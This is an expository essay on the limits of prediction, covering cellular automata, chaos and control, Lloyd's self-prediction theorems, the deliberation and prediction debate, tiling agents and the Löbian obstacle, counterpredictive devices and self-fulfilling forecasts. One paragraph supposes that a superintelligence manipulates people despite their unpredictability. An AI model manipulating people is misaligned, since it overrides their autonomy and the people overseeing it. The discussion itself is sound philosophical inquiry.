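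Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for coarse-grained descriptions of all 256 simple automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and checked whether the blocks followed a rule of their own. A rule counted only if simplifying the starting row and then running the rule gave the same result as running the original automaton and then simplifying.

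Rule 146 produces a complicated, seemingly random pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Solid black strips therefore shrink steadily from both ends. A strip thirty cells wide will disappear in fifteen steps, and an agent can foresee this without calculating the rest of the pattern.

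They found coarse-grained descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was among the other sixteen, and they could not tell whether they had failed for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason. A coarse-grained description doesn't always help, because some are nearly as complicated as the original and others are trivial. One description of Rule 110 captures only the fact that white-black-white-black-white can appear in the starting row but never afterwards.

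Israeli and Goldenfeld present Rule 110 as a proven case of an irreducible system with predictable features. Its irreducibility is unproven by Zwirn and Delahaye's stricter standard, and the example would be of little practical use even if it were proven. Rule 146 is a more useful example, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible either. To show that an irreducible system can have a useful feature that is predictable, Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton in which each cell has a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. An agent can ignore the letters and predict the digits easily, but only because the letters don't affect the digits.

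Physics has better examples of useful coarse-graining, though these also come without proofs of irreducibility. Krumm and Müller point out that astronomers can predict a gas planet's orbit from Kepler's laws without tracking its molecules. Whether an agent can foresee enough depends on what it cares about. A coarse-grained forecast of tomorrow's temperature is enough for someone setting a thermostat, but it doesn't help a gambler who has bet on the exact final digit of the reading.

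### Control without complete foresight

Heninger concludes from the pinball calculation that an agent can't plan a consistently successful strategy if it can't predict what will happen. Heninger explains that professional players still do very well because they avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and sends it back to them.

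Readers of the version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong thought that this undermined the conclusion. One reviewer accepted the mathematics but argued that how hard something is to predict does not determine how hard it is to control. The reviewer quoted the writer Gwern, who said that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and are limited mainly by fatigue. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that such arguments prove too much, because they would apply equally well to humans.

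One way to control a chaotic process is to keep correcting it. Suppose a robot can measure the ball's path after every bounce and nudge it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of where it should be. The error grows to about half a millimetre by the next disc, and the robot corrects it again. It can keep the ball between the discs indefinitely, even though it could not have forecast more than three bounces from the launch. If it could act only after every third bounce, the error would reach 1.25 centimetres, which is less than the disc's radius. By a fourth bounce the error would exceed 6 centimetres, and the ball could miss the disc.

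Speed can therefore make up for poor foresight. One of the readers gives the example of a fusion reactor, where fast control systems hold in place a plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. An agent that can correct errors this quickly may be confident of the result an hour ahead without knowing what corrections it will make, just as the passenger could be sure of reaching the airport without knowing the turns.

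An agent can correct course only while it can still observe and influence the process. Readers of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* discussed how far a small push could steer a chaotic system. In principle, an agent that knows the system well enough can produce large effects with very little effort, because the system is sensitive to small changes. But one reader pointed out that the system will drift away again once the agent loses contact with it. Other agents may also be watching, and those that react faster can cancel the push with much less intelligence than planning it required.

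Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people, because it could not always predict how somebody would respond. AI Impacts concedes that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable. Some readers agreed, pointing out that human manipulators already succeed without being able to forecast their victims' thoughts. One reader found it somewhat reassuring that, if the manipulator has to keep intervening, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to break its influence.

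An agent can also reshape its surroundings so that it has less to predict. A pinball player who didn't care about the rules could put a magnet under the table or block the gap between the flippers. One reader suggests changing taxes and insurance decades in advance so that fewer people build holiday homes on the coast, which would reduce the damage from hurricanes that nobody can yet forecast.

Finally, an agent can choose options whose results are easy to foresee. In an example from the same reader, one action leads somewhere so chaotic that the agent cannot predict even the next step, while the other is certain to bring the greatest possible reward. The agent should always take the second action, and it can do so without learning anything about the first.

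The choice is harder when the predictable option is worse on average. Suppose one action always brings a reward of 10, and another brings 30 or nothing with equal probability, depending on a chaotic process. An agent that wants the highest average reward will take the gamble, which averages 15. An observer who knows the agent's goal can predict this choice, but neither the observer nor the agent can foresee whether it will bring 30 or nothing.

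## Can an agent predict its own decision before it has made it?

The agent in the last example can tell at once that it will take the gamble, because it only has to compare an average of 15 with a certain 10. A family choosing between two houses may need weeks to decide, but may want to know now which one it will pick so that it can contact the local schools. Such a forecast of one's own later decision or behaviour is called a self-prediction.

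The physicist Seth Lloyd argues in *A Turing test for free will* (2013) that no agent can always predict its own decisions, even in a world without chance. He gives two proofs, one for agents with unlimited time to think and one for agents with a deadline. Lloyd thinks this limit explains why people feel free.

### The halting argument

Lloyd calls anything that makes decisions a decider and treats it as a computer program. The decider receives a yes-or-no question and answers yes, answers no or goes on thinking for ever. Lloyd includes people and animals, because a computer could in principle simulate the known laws of physics and therefore a brain.

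A general predictor would work for any decider and any question, always finish, and correctly report whether the decider will answer yes, answer no or never decide. To show that no such method exists, Lloyd adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem).

Every decider is a program, so we can give each one a number and use the same numbers to label the questions. If a general predictor existed, somebody could use it to write a contrarian decider that works like this:

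1. It receives question k.
2. It uses the general predictor to find out how decider k will answer question k.
3. If the prediction is yes, it answers no. If the prediction is no or never, it answers yes.

The contrarian is also a program, so it has a number, say 57. When somebody asks it question 57, it looks up the prediction for decider 57, which is itself, and does something other than what was predicted. The prediction is wrong whatever it is, so no general predictor can exist.

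Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) construct a similar program in *Uncomputability and free will*. They point out that the contradiction disappears if the predictor runs forever when predicting the contrarian. They also suggest that free will involves something beyond physics that no program can simulate. The proof doesn't support this, because the contrarian is an ordinary program.

Some predictions are hard because the agent may never reach a decision. Suppose a mathematician will accept a job as soon as her computer finds a counterexample to a certain conjecture. Anyone who could predict whether she will ever accept could also settle the conjecture. Allowing the predictor a few mistakes doesn't remove the problem. Lloyd notes that any method must still fail in some fraction of cases, although better methods can make that fraction smaller.

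The proof assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real agent has. A computer with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, so if it runs long enough without stopping, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, a predictor could wait for this repetition, but the wait might be far longer than the age of the universe. Lloyd's other proof is more relevant to real decisions.

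### Decisions with a deadline

Lloyd gives the example of a dog deciding whether to run away. If it has not decided by a certain point, it will have to fight. When every decider has a deadline, a general predictor is possible, because it can run a copy of the decider until the deadline and count a missing decision as a no. But Lloyd uses a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965 to show that no general predictor can always be faster than the deciders it predicts.

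Let T be the number of computing steps a decider may take. (T can increase with the length of the question and of the decider's program.) Imagine a table with a row for every decider that answers within T steps and a column for every question. Its first few entries might be:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
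| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decider 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Contrarian | no | yes | no | yes |

The contrarian reverses each of the bold answers on the diagonal. It disagrees with decider 1 about question 1, with decider 2 about question 2, and so on. It therefore cannot be any decider in the table, however far the table continues.

Suppose a general predictor could find any entry in the table within T steps. The contrarian could use it to look up the right entry on the diagonal, reverse it and answer in time. But then the contrarian would belong in the table, which contains every decider that answers in time. So any general predictor must take longer than T steps for some decisions.

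In symbols, let f(d, k) be the predictor's forecast of how decider d will answer question k. The contrarian's answer is:

g(k) = NOT f(k, k)

If g is the contrarian's own number, a correct predictor must give f(g, g) = g(g), but the contrarian's rule makes g(g) the opposite of f(g, g). The contrarian also needs a few steps to copy the question and reverse the answer, so the proof does not rule out a predictor that beats the deadline by only those few steps. Lloyd reports that Hartmanis and Stearns could compute the contrarian's answers in on the order of T² steps, or roughly a trillion if T is a million.

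The same argument applies to self-prediction. A decider that can run any program can also run a copy of itself, so we can ask it what it is going to decide. Lloyd shows that it cannot always answer within the time it has to make the decision.

### Why more intelligence does not help

An agent that thinks faster can predict more of the other agents, but its own decisions may become harder to predict. Suppose an upgrade makes an agent a thousand times faster. If we ignore the extra work of running a copy, it now needs only 3.6 seconds to replay a decision that used to take an hour. But if it spends an hour on a new decision, replaying that decision will also take an hour. A predictor that still runs at the old speed would need a thousand hours, or about six weeks.

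The upgrade therefore makes the agent harder for others to predict by this method, and no better at predicting itself. T is a number of steps rather than seconds, so an outsider with a faster computer might still learn the decision before the agent does. Lloyd accepts that a neuroscientist monitoring someone's brain might know that person's decision before the person does.

### Decisions that are easy to foresee

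For years, Lloyd and his wife had lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that he might choose anything, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

This is compatible with both theorems because, like Rice's theorem, they apply only to methods that have to work for every program. Given any predictor, the proofs construct a decider that it gets wrong, but a different predictor may get that decider right. Lloyd's wife only had to predict Lloyd, and his habit gave her a shortcut. A known policy can also provide a shortcut. Someone who always buys the cheapest ticket can predict which airline they will choose as soon as they see the prices.

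Lloyd's proof shows that a general method for predicting our decisions must sometimes use at least as much computation as making them. It doesn't show that prediction takes that much on average, as he claims. Krumm and Müller describe a program that calculates an enormous prime number and then gives the same blank answer whatever the question was. Running it may take a very long time, but anyone who reads the code can predict its output immediately. Similarly, some people deliberate for a week over invitations that they always accept, so their decisions are easy to predict.

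A rational person who can have either £10 or £5 for nothing will predictably take the £10, which is a counterexample to Lloyd's further claim that our behaviour becomes provably unpredictable just when we behave rationally. His proof requires a decider that can run any program, including the one used to predict it. A thermostat can't do this, because it has only two internal states, but a phone's operating system can if it has enough memory. The theorem therefore applies to agents that are versatile enough, even if they aren't especially rational or intelligent.

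Lloyd proposes a test of four questions that an agent can ask itself. The agent asks whether it makes decisions, whether it makes them by reasoning that a computer could carry out, whether it can model itself and other deciders, and whether it can predict its own decisions. An agent that answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe it has free will. Lloyd says that an agent that answers yes to all four is lying. That is too strong, because the agent may be able to predict most of its decisions, and the theorems only rule out predicting all of them.

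### Does predicting an agent require re-running it?

Krumm and Müller ask whether every successful prediction must include something like a copy of the agent. Their example is John Smith, a cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Other mornings he remembers his travels in Vietnam and makes pho. Suppose physics is deterministic, and one evening a machine scans his flat and his brain and sends the data to a computer in a safe, which then works out what he will have for breakfast.

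The computer might finish before or after John eats, but Krumm and Müller think the timing doesn't affect whether he is the source of his decision. Even if the answer arrived after breakfast, John might worry that the computer had reached it from the previous evening's data, and that his thoughts that morning had no influence on it. They think the important question is whether the computer had to go through something corresponding to those thoughts.

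A process has computational sourcehood if predicting its results typically requires a nearly exact representation of everything relevant in it. Computational irreducibility rules out substantial shortcuts, and sourcehood would also rule out slow methods that reach the right answer without representing the process this closely.

Krumm and Müller conjecture that many processes have this property. Roughly, they think that any universal computer will reproduce the results of most programs by running them step by step. Textbook universal computers work this way, and the state of the simulated program is easy to read from the computer's memory. But they could not find a precise version of the conjecture that they could defend for every universal computer.

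The conjecture cannot be true of every program, because somebody could build a universal computer that recognises the wasteful prime-number program and gives the blank answer at once. It is therefore limited to a large and varied set of programs. It also requires a definition of what it means for a computer's memory to contain a copy of a program's state. A natural one is that a simple procedure can extract the state from the memory.

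This definition is too broad, because a computer that only counts steps would qualify as a simulation of every program. A procedure could read the count, run some other program for that many steps itself, and report the result. Requiring the procedure to be fast does not exclude this case, because it needs only time proportional to the count.

The definition can also leave out real simulations. A universal computer could run a program step by step but keep nearly all of the program's memory encrypted, decrypting only the part it needed at each moment. No simple procedure could then extract the program's state. Krumm and Müller suggest defining a copy by its structure instead, so that similar states of the program correspond to similar states of the computer, but they leave the conjecture unsettled.

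Even if someone proved it, an observer who only has to predict John's decision might not need to re-run his reasoning. A neighbour, for example, may have noticed that he makes the omelette on his wedding anniversary.

Programs can also predict one another by proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) studies agents that can read each other's code. Suppose two agents will each cooperate only after establishing that the other will. If each tries to find out by running the other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end. The paper's agents instead look for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other will cooperate. If the length limit is high enough, both find a proof and cooperate.

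This works because of Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving statements. By this theorem, a system that can prove "if C is provable, then C is true" can also prove C itself. Here C is the statement that both agents cooperate. If there is a short enough proof of C, both agents will find it and cooperate, which makes C true. The system can prove this from the agents' code, so it can also prove C. (The paper uses a version of the theorem that accounts for proof length.) An agent that finds a proof of C has therefore predicted its own action as well as the other's, without running either program.

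### Can an agent assign probabilities to its own options?

Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, think that an agent should not assign probabilities to its options while it is choosing between them. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. On this view, a diner who is deciding between red and white wine should not think, for example, that there is a 70 per cent chance she will choose red.

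*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) supports this with an argument about betting. Suppose the diner prefers red, and somebody offers her a bet that pays £10 if she chooses it. She should be willing to pay any price below £10, because she can take the bet and then win it by choosing red. If the price she will pay measures how probable she thinks it is that she will choose red, she must be certain that she will. But Levi also holds that people can deliberate only about options they consider serious possibilities. White would then no longer be one of her options, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. He concludes that she should not assign a probability to choosing red.

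Levi was replying to Wlodek Rabinowicz, who had criticised the argument in 2002. Rabinowicz pointed out that someone might be willing to take the bet and choose red as a package, but not to take the bet alone. If she doubted that she would choose red, she might worry about losing her stake. Levi answered that she controls both the bet and the wine, so she has no reason for doubt.

A better objection, from Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), is that a bet can affect the event it is about. Hájek is confident every night that he will fall asleep, but he would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. The bet on red likewise gives the diner a new reason to choose red, so the price she would pay for it does not measure how likely she was to choose red before the bet was offered. Levi grants that his argument assumes probabilities are the same as betting rates.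 Without this assumption, he thinks an agent could assign probabilities to its options, but that they would be useless in deliberation.

Spohn had argued in 1977 that such probabilities have no role in making a decision, because an agent should choose whatever it likes best, however likely it is to choose it. James Joyce partly agrees, in a passage that *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes. He says that it is always a mistake to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". But he sees no need to banish the probabilities, because they do not enter the calculation of what to do. For a commuter, the expected value of taking the train is:

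E[value | train] = Σ P(outcome | train) × value(outcome)

If nine trains in ten arrive on time, that figure is the same whether the commuter is 20 per cent or 80 per cent likely to take the train.

The commuter may still need the probability for another purpose, such as telling a friend where to wait. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either. Similarly, the family choosing between two houses needs some idea of which one it will pick when deciding which schools to contact first.

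These probabilities can also change sensibly before the decision is final. Hájek describes someone weighing job offers from two universities when one raises its offer by $10,000. This person would naturally think they are now more likely to accept that offer, even though they are still deciding.

Hájek also has a convincing answer to Levi's worry that rational choice would have nothing to exclude. An agent may be certain that it will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational, and it deliberates to find out. An agent that saw the answer immediately would not need to deliberate. Lloyd's theorems show that real agents cannot always see the answer in advance, and until they do, they can reasonably use probabilities to express their uncertainty.

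Some theorists even describe deliberation as a process of revising these probabilities. In models by Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius, an agent starts with a probability for each option and calculates what it can expect on average. It then raises the probability of any option that is better than this average, and repeats the process. Suppose red wine is worth 10 to the diner, white is worth 8, and she starts at 50 per cent for each. One possible rule for updating p, her probability of choosing red, is:

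new p = (p + gain) / (1 + gain)

Here the gain is the value of red minus the current average. The average starts at 9, so the gain is 1 and p rises to 75 per cent. It then rises to 83, 88 and 90 per cent, approaching certainty.

Liu and Price (2019) think in *Heart of DARCness* that much of the dispute is about words. They imagine a detective, Marple, who is 75 per cent confident that the butler did it until she finds new evidence at lunch. While she paces the garden thinking about it, a constable who reported that she was 75 per cent confident would mislead his superiors. She may well remember the figure, but she no longer relies on it. A deliberating agent may be in the same position, and whether we say that it still has a probability for its own decision depends on what we mean by "probability".

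Liu and Price also think that deciding is different from other ways of updating. In their example, a guesthouse owner asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision and the second for a prediction. But if she asks whether he expects to order toast today, he will normally answer by deciding whether to have it. His phone could predict his order, but it does not share responsibility for his choice. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, they argue that Joyce's view is effectively Levi's in different terms.

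This plausibly describes how people usually treat questions about what they are about to do, but it does not show that they lack the information to make a prediction. If the guest has ordered toast on nine of the last ten mornings, he can make the same forecast as his phone, and it will be just as accurate as long as making it does not change his mind.

### Trusting a later self

An agent can have good reason to leave a decision to its later self even if it can't predict what that self will do. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and tomorrow the agent will run a test that identifies the right box nine times in ten. Today it can't predict which box it will choose, but, like the passenger on the way to the airport, it can predict the outcome. It expects a 90 per cent chance of winning if it waits and only 50 per cent if it chooses now.

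To trust its later self in this way, the agent has to know that it will still want the prize and will use the test properly. This is harder to know if the later self is a much more capable reasoner, perhaps because the agent has rewritten its own code. In their report for MIRI, Fallenstein and Soares call reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection. They argue that standard expected utility theory does not describe this kind of reasoning. An ideal agent in that theory calculates the consequences of everything it could do, including building a successor, so it would have to work out the successor's actions in advance.

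Fallenstein and Soares therefore review work on agents that rely on formal proofs. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs more quickly. It does not know what the successor will do, so it would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
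2. Everything the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

Step 2 is a problem if both agents use the same formal system, because the first agent then has to prove, within that system, that whatever the system proves is true. This includes proving "if the system proves that 1 equals 2, then 1 equals 2". By Löb's theorem, the system could then prove that 1 equals 2, so a consistent system cannot prove step 2. Löb's theorem, which allowed two agents to predict each other's cooperation, also prevents an agent from proving that its own reasoning is sound.

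Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff discussed this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in a 2013 paper on tiling agents. According to the LessWrong entry *tiling agents*, an agent tiles if it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same.

The agent can still check any particular proof line by line, such as its successor's proof that a certain bridge is safe. But if it had to do this for every action, it would lose much of the benefit of a faster successor. *Working through a small tiling result* suggests that the problem comes from requiring a proof of fixed length to guarantee all future proofs, however long.

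One solution is to give the successor a weaker formal system, which the first agent can prove sound using its own stronger one. Each successor must then do the same, so each generation can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports two constructions that limit this decline. In each, every agent in an endless sequence can justify activating the next, and their ability to prove things never falls below a chosen level. The paper also considers allowing the successor to prove theorems but not to act, which makes trust easier to justify but leaves the first agent to take every action itself.

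The obstacle also affects ordinary models of rational agents. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences that refer to its own beliefs. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use these logics in most of their models of agency. The paper proposes two alternatives that avoid the problem.

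An agent may not need a proof that its later self will always be right. The agent with the boxes was willing to wait for a test that it expected to fail one time in ten. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a forum post about tiling, has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because results that use probabilities seem strong enough.

These results have a different limitation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, describes a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport that, under certain assumptions, their agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One of these assumptions is that the agent is logically omniscient. Such an agent would not have to trust a successor's calculations, because it would already know their results.

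Abram Demski is now studying when one reasoner with limited computing power should trust another. As MATS's *Abram Demski* describes the project, both reasoners assign probabilities to statements they have not yet been able to prove or disprove, and improve these estimates over time. One reasoner represents human progress in science and philosophy, and the other represents progress by AI.

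## Does telling an agent the prediction make it unpredictable?

Lloyd's contrarian decider has to compute a prediction of its own behaviour before it can defy that prediction. If somebody tells it the prediction, it needs almost no computing power. For example, a box could have a red lamp, a green lamp and a button for each. A visitor predicts which lamp will light by pressing the matching button, and a minute later the box lights the other one. If nobody presses a button, the box lights the red lamp. Philosophers call such a box a counterpredictive device.

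Nothing in the box is random, yet the visitor's prediction is always wrong. If P is the prediction and A is the lamp that lights, the wiring ensures that:

A = not-P

If an agent does the opposite of any prediction P that it hears, its action A is not-P. A correct prediction requires P = A, and therefore P = not-P, which has no solution. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) applies this equation to any such agent, for example a stubborn voter who finds out how a computer expects her to vote.

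Knowing more about the agent does not help a visitor enter a correct prediction. A visitor who understands the wiring knows that pressing the red button will light the green lamp, but can't predict green by pressing the green button instead, because that would light the red lamp.

The same problem can arise in a computer without a separate device. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael imagines a machine built to answer any question about the physical world. Somebody asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "yes", it is wrong because its answer is not "no". If it displays "no", it is wrong because its answer is "no".

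### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

This puzzle came out of a debate about determinism. Laplace's all-knowing intellect can calculate the future without disturbing it, but real predictors are part of the world they predict. In 1950, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a machine inside the world could not fully predict its own future, even if nothing happened by chance.

Rummens and Cuypers summarise two of Popper's arguments about a predictor's capacity. He argued that a machine can't describe its own act of describing, and that it can't hold enough information about itself. Another of his arguments relies on Gödel's theorem that a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Popper considers a machine that has to predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a designer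 could make the machine return an error message to every mathematical question, and it could then easily predict its response. According to Takacs, Popper thought that these limits gave even classical mechanics a kind of indeterminacy, and that free will would be impossible without it.

The brain scientist Donald MacKay focused instead on what the agent believes. Suppose a scientist works out from the state of a woman's brain that she will order soup. The forecast is based on her brain before she hears it. If she then believes it, her brain changes, and the forecast may no longer apply. MacKay concluded that her choice remains logically indeterminate until she makes it, even if her brain obeys deterministic laws.

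Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth present this as a dilemma. If the woman believes the forecast, she can make it false, and if it is certain to come true only when she disbelieves it, she has to disbelieve something true. But the scientist may be able to find a forecast that stays correct even if she hears and believes it, such as a forecast that she will choose soup when soup is what she wants.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that an agent can be unpredictable even if nobody tells it the prediction. An insurer who refuses to cover a driver against collisions reveals that they expect a crash, and the driver may then take more care. A capable enough agent may not even need a hint, because it can work out the prediction itself.

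Scriven's proof is about a target that values surprise more than any difference between its options. For example, a general may slightly prefer the coast road to the mountain road, but care much more about not being where the enemy expects. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose an enemy spy's information implies that the general will take the coast road.
2. The general knows what information the spy has, and has time to work out what it implies.
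3. The general therefore takes the mountain road.
4. So the spy's information implied something false. If all of it was true, it cannot have implied any prediction.

Scriven thought this was a more serious problem than having to keep predictions secret. He wrote that "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

Scriven proposed an experiment to answer the objection that people can defy a prediction only when the predictor knows too little. A psychologist guesses at random whether a subject will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and the subject turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted. If the subject defies ten guesses in a row, there is only a 1 in 1,024 chance that none of the guesses matched the all-knowing prediction.

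### Can both sides finish their calculations?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Richardson point out that Scriven's proof tacitly assumes the spy and the general can both have enough time to finish their calculations. The spy's failure is significant only if the spy has everything a predictor could need, including enough time, and the general needs enough time to duplicate the spy's calculation. These requirements may conflict, because the amount of calculation each side needs depends on how much the other does.

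Suppose duplicating the other side's calculation always takes ten steps more than the calculation itself. If the general uses 1,000 steps, the spy needs 1,010. To duplicate those, the general needs 1,020, and the spy then needs 1,030. No pair of numbers lets both of them finish. If the spy has more computing time, the general never learns the prediction and the spy is right, but if the general has more, the spy has to guess.

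Lewis and Richardson accept that for any spy there could be a general who escapes prediction, and for any general a spy who predicts him. They deny that this gives Scriven what he wanted, a general whom no possible spy could predict. A general who could calculate without limit would escape every spy. But if the spy could do the same, each might wait forever for the other, and they do not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

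This is a good answer to Scriven, but it doesn't help the visitor with the box. The box doesn't need to duplicate the visitor's reasoning, because the visitor tells it the result. Anticipating the reversal and switching to the other button doesn't help either, since the box responds to the final prediction. Rummens and Cuypers add that a faster predictor could win by waiting until the target no longer had time to react, but that this would hardly count as a prediction. So a target needs enough computing power to reproduce a secret prediction before it can defy it, but even a box with two lamps can defy a public one.

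### The paradox of predictability

Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if Laplace's intellect had to reveal its prediction to a counterpredictive device. Determinism seems to guarantee that the intellect can predict correctly, yet the device makes any prediction revealed to it false. This puzzle is now known as the paradox of predictability.

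Rummens and Cuypers resolve it by counting equations. In a deterministic world, the initial state U₀ settles both what the predictor announces and what the target does:

P = g(U₀)

A = h(U₀)

A successful prediction also has to satisfy P = A. That makes three equations with only two unknowns, so there may be no solution. An observer outside the world makes a separate prediction, P*, which doesn't affect anything inside it. P* only has to equal A, so determinism guarantees that an outside observer who knows the laws and the initial state can predict correctly, but it doesn't guarantee this for a predictor inside the world.

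Predictors inside the world often succeed anyway, because their predictions hardly affect their targets. An astronomer's computer exerts a gravitational pull on Jupiter, but the pull is far too weak to spoil a forecast of the planet's position.

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers explains the paradox differently, tracing it to Turing's work on the halting problem. His explanation may fit some versions of the paradox, but it does not fit the box, because anyone who knows which button the visitor will press can compute what the box will do, and the visitor still can't enter a correct prediction. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that the paradox is a more serious problem than philosophers have recognized and that the existing solutions are inadequate.

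Some philosophers have used the paradox to defend free will in a deterministic world. Syrakos (2024) argues in *Free will and the paradox of predictability* that this is a mistake. Rummens and Cuypers also deny that unpredictability amounts to freedom. The box falsifies every prediction it receives, but it isn't free. Someone who is told they will help a neighbour mend a shed tomorrow, and sees no good reason not to, is no less free for doing so.

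### Sealed predictions

A predictor inside the universe can escape the paradox by keeping its prediction from affecting the target. For example, a bystander who sees the visitor press the red button can write "green" on a piece of paper and be right every time.

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, applies this to people. Alice predicts what Bob will do, seals the prediction in an envelope and lets him open it after he has acted. If her predictions are reliable, Aaronson thinks, they will probably change Bob's view of himself as much as hearing them in advance would. He also thinks Alice's predictions seem to threaten Bob's free will more than any predictions Bob could make about himself.

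Alice can also use a cryptographic commitment, so that Bob doesn't have to trust her with the envelope. She writes "Bob will accept the job", adds a long random number, and runs the text through a function that is practically impossible to reverse. She gives Bob the output. After he decides, she reveals the original text, and he checks that it produces the same output. The random number prevents him from running the "accept" and "refuse" versions through the function himself to see which one matches.

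Lloyd's theorem about deadlines allows Alice to predict Bob in time if her computer is fast enough. Aaronson says she needs only a bit more computing power than Bob. The overhead can be much smaller than the T² steps that Lloyd reported, because a single program can simulate any n²-step program in about n^2.0001 steps.

Aaronson considers information a more serious obstacle than speed. To simulate Bob, Alice may have to learn the state of his brain in great detail without destroying it, and Aaronson thinks it is an open scientific question whether physics allows this. Cruder forecasts require much less information. Researchers have used brain scans to predict, at least four seconds ahead, which of two buttons people would press, with about 60 per cent accuracy. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked people to type the letters G and H in any order and guessed each letter from patterns in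 the earlier ones. It was regularly right about 70 per cent of the time.

Bob may learn Alice's prediction even if she seals it in an envelope. She may give it away by acting on it, as the insurance agent did, or he may work it out himself if he knows what she knows and can calculate as well as she can. Scriven accepts that a predictor can still succeed if the target is wrong about what the predictor knows. He advises anyone with such an advantage to save it for when much is at stake, because using it may reveal it.

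Even knowing that a prediction exists can change what someone does. In another of Scriven's examples, a man smirks and tells a friend that he knows whether the friend will marry a certain woman. If the friend cares enough about proving him wrong, he may decide by tossing a coin. Alice therefore has to predict what Bob will do when he knows there is an envelope. The more intelligent Bob is, the more he can infer from her behaviour, so she may have to hide more from him.

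### Public forecasts that come true

Few people do the opposite of what is predicted as reliably as the box does, and a forecaster who knows how people will react to a prediction can allow for their reaction. In 1954, the social scientist Herbert Simon showed that this can make correct public predictions possible. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, showed the same thing that year.

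Suppose a swimming club posts a forecast every Friday of the share of members who will come on Saturday. The members dislike crowds, so if the forecast is p, the share who come is:

0.7 − 0.4p

If the club posts nothing, 60 per cent come. A secret forecast of 60 per cent would therefore be right, but posting it would bring only 46 per cent. The club needs a forecast that equals the turnout it produces:

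p = 0.7 − 0.4p

The only solution is p = 0.5. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, because putting 0.5 into the formula gives 0.5 back.

The club can also find the fixed point without knowing the formula. If it posts 60 per cent in the first week and the previous week's turnout every week after that, the turnouts will be 46, 52, 49 and 50 per cent. Each error is 40 per cent as large as the one before. This method doesn't always work. If the turnout were 1 − p, it would alternate between 40 and 60 per cent for ever, although a forecast of 50 per cent would be right.

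A fixed point must exist whenever turnout changes continuously, without jumps, as the forecast changes. A forecast of 0 cannot be higher than the turnout it produces, and a forecast of 1 cannot be lower, so forecast and turnout must be equal for at least one forecast from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains how Simon applied the theorem to election polls, and how Grunberg and Modigliani applied it to a market where the forecast price affects suppliers' expectations and therefore the actual price.

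Scriven objected that the vote may jump as the forecast changes. Suppose a candidate will get 52 per cent of the vote unless a forecast shows her winning, in which case some of her supporters will switch to the underdog and she will get 47 per cent. A forecast of 52 per cent produces 47, and a forecast of 47 produces 52. No forecast is right, because her vote drops from 52 to 47 per cent when the forecast passes 50. If so few supporters switched that she still got 51 per cent, a forecast of 51 would be right.

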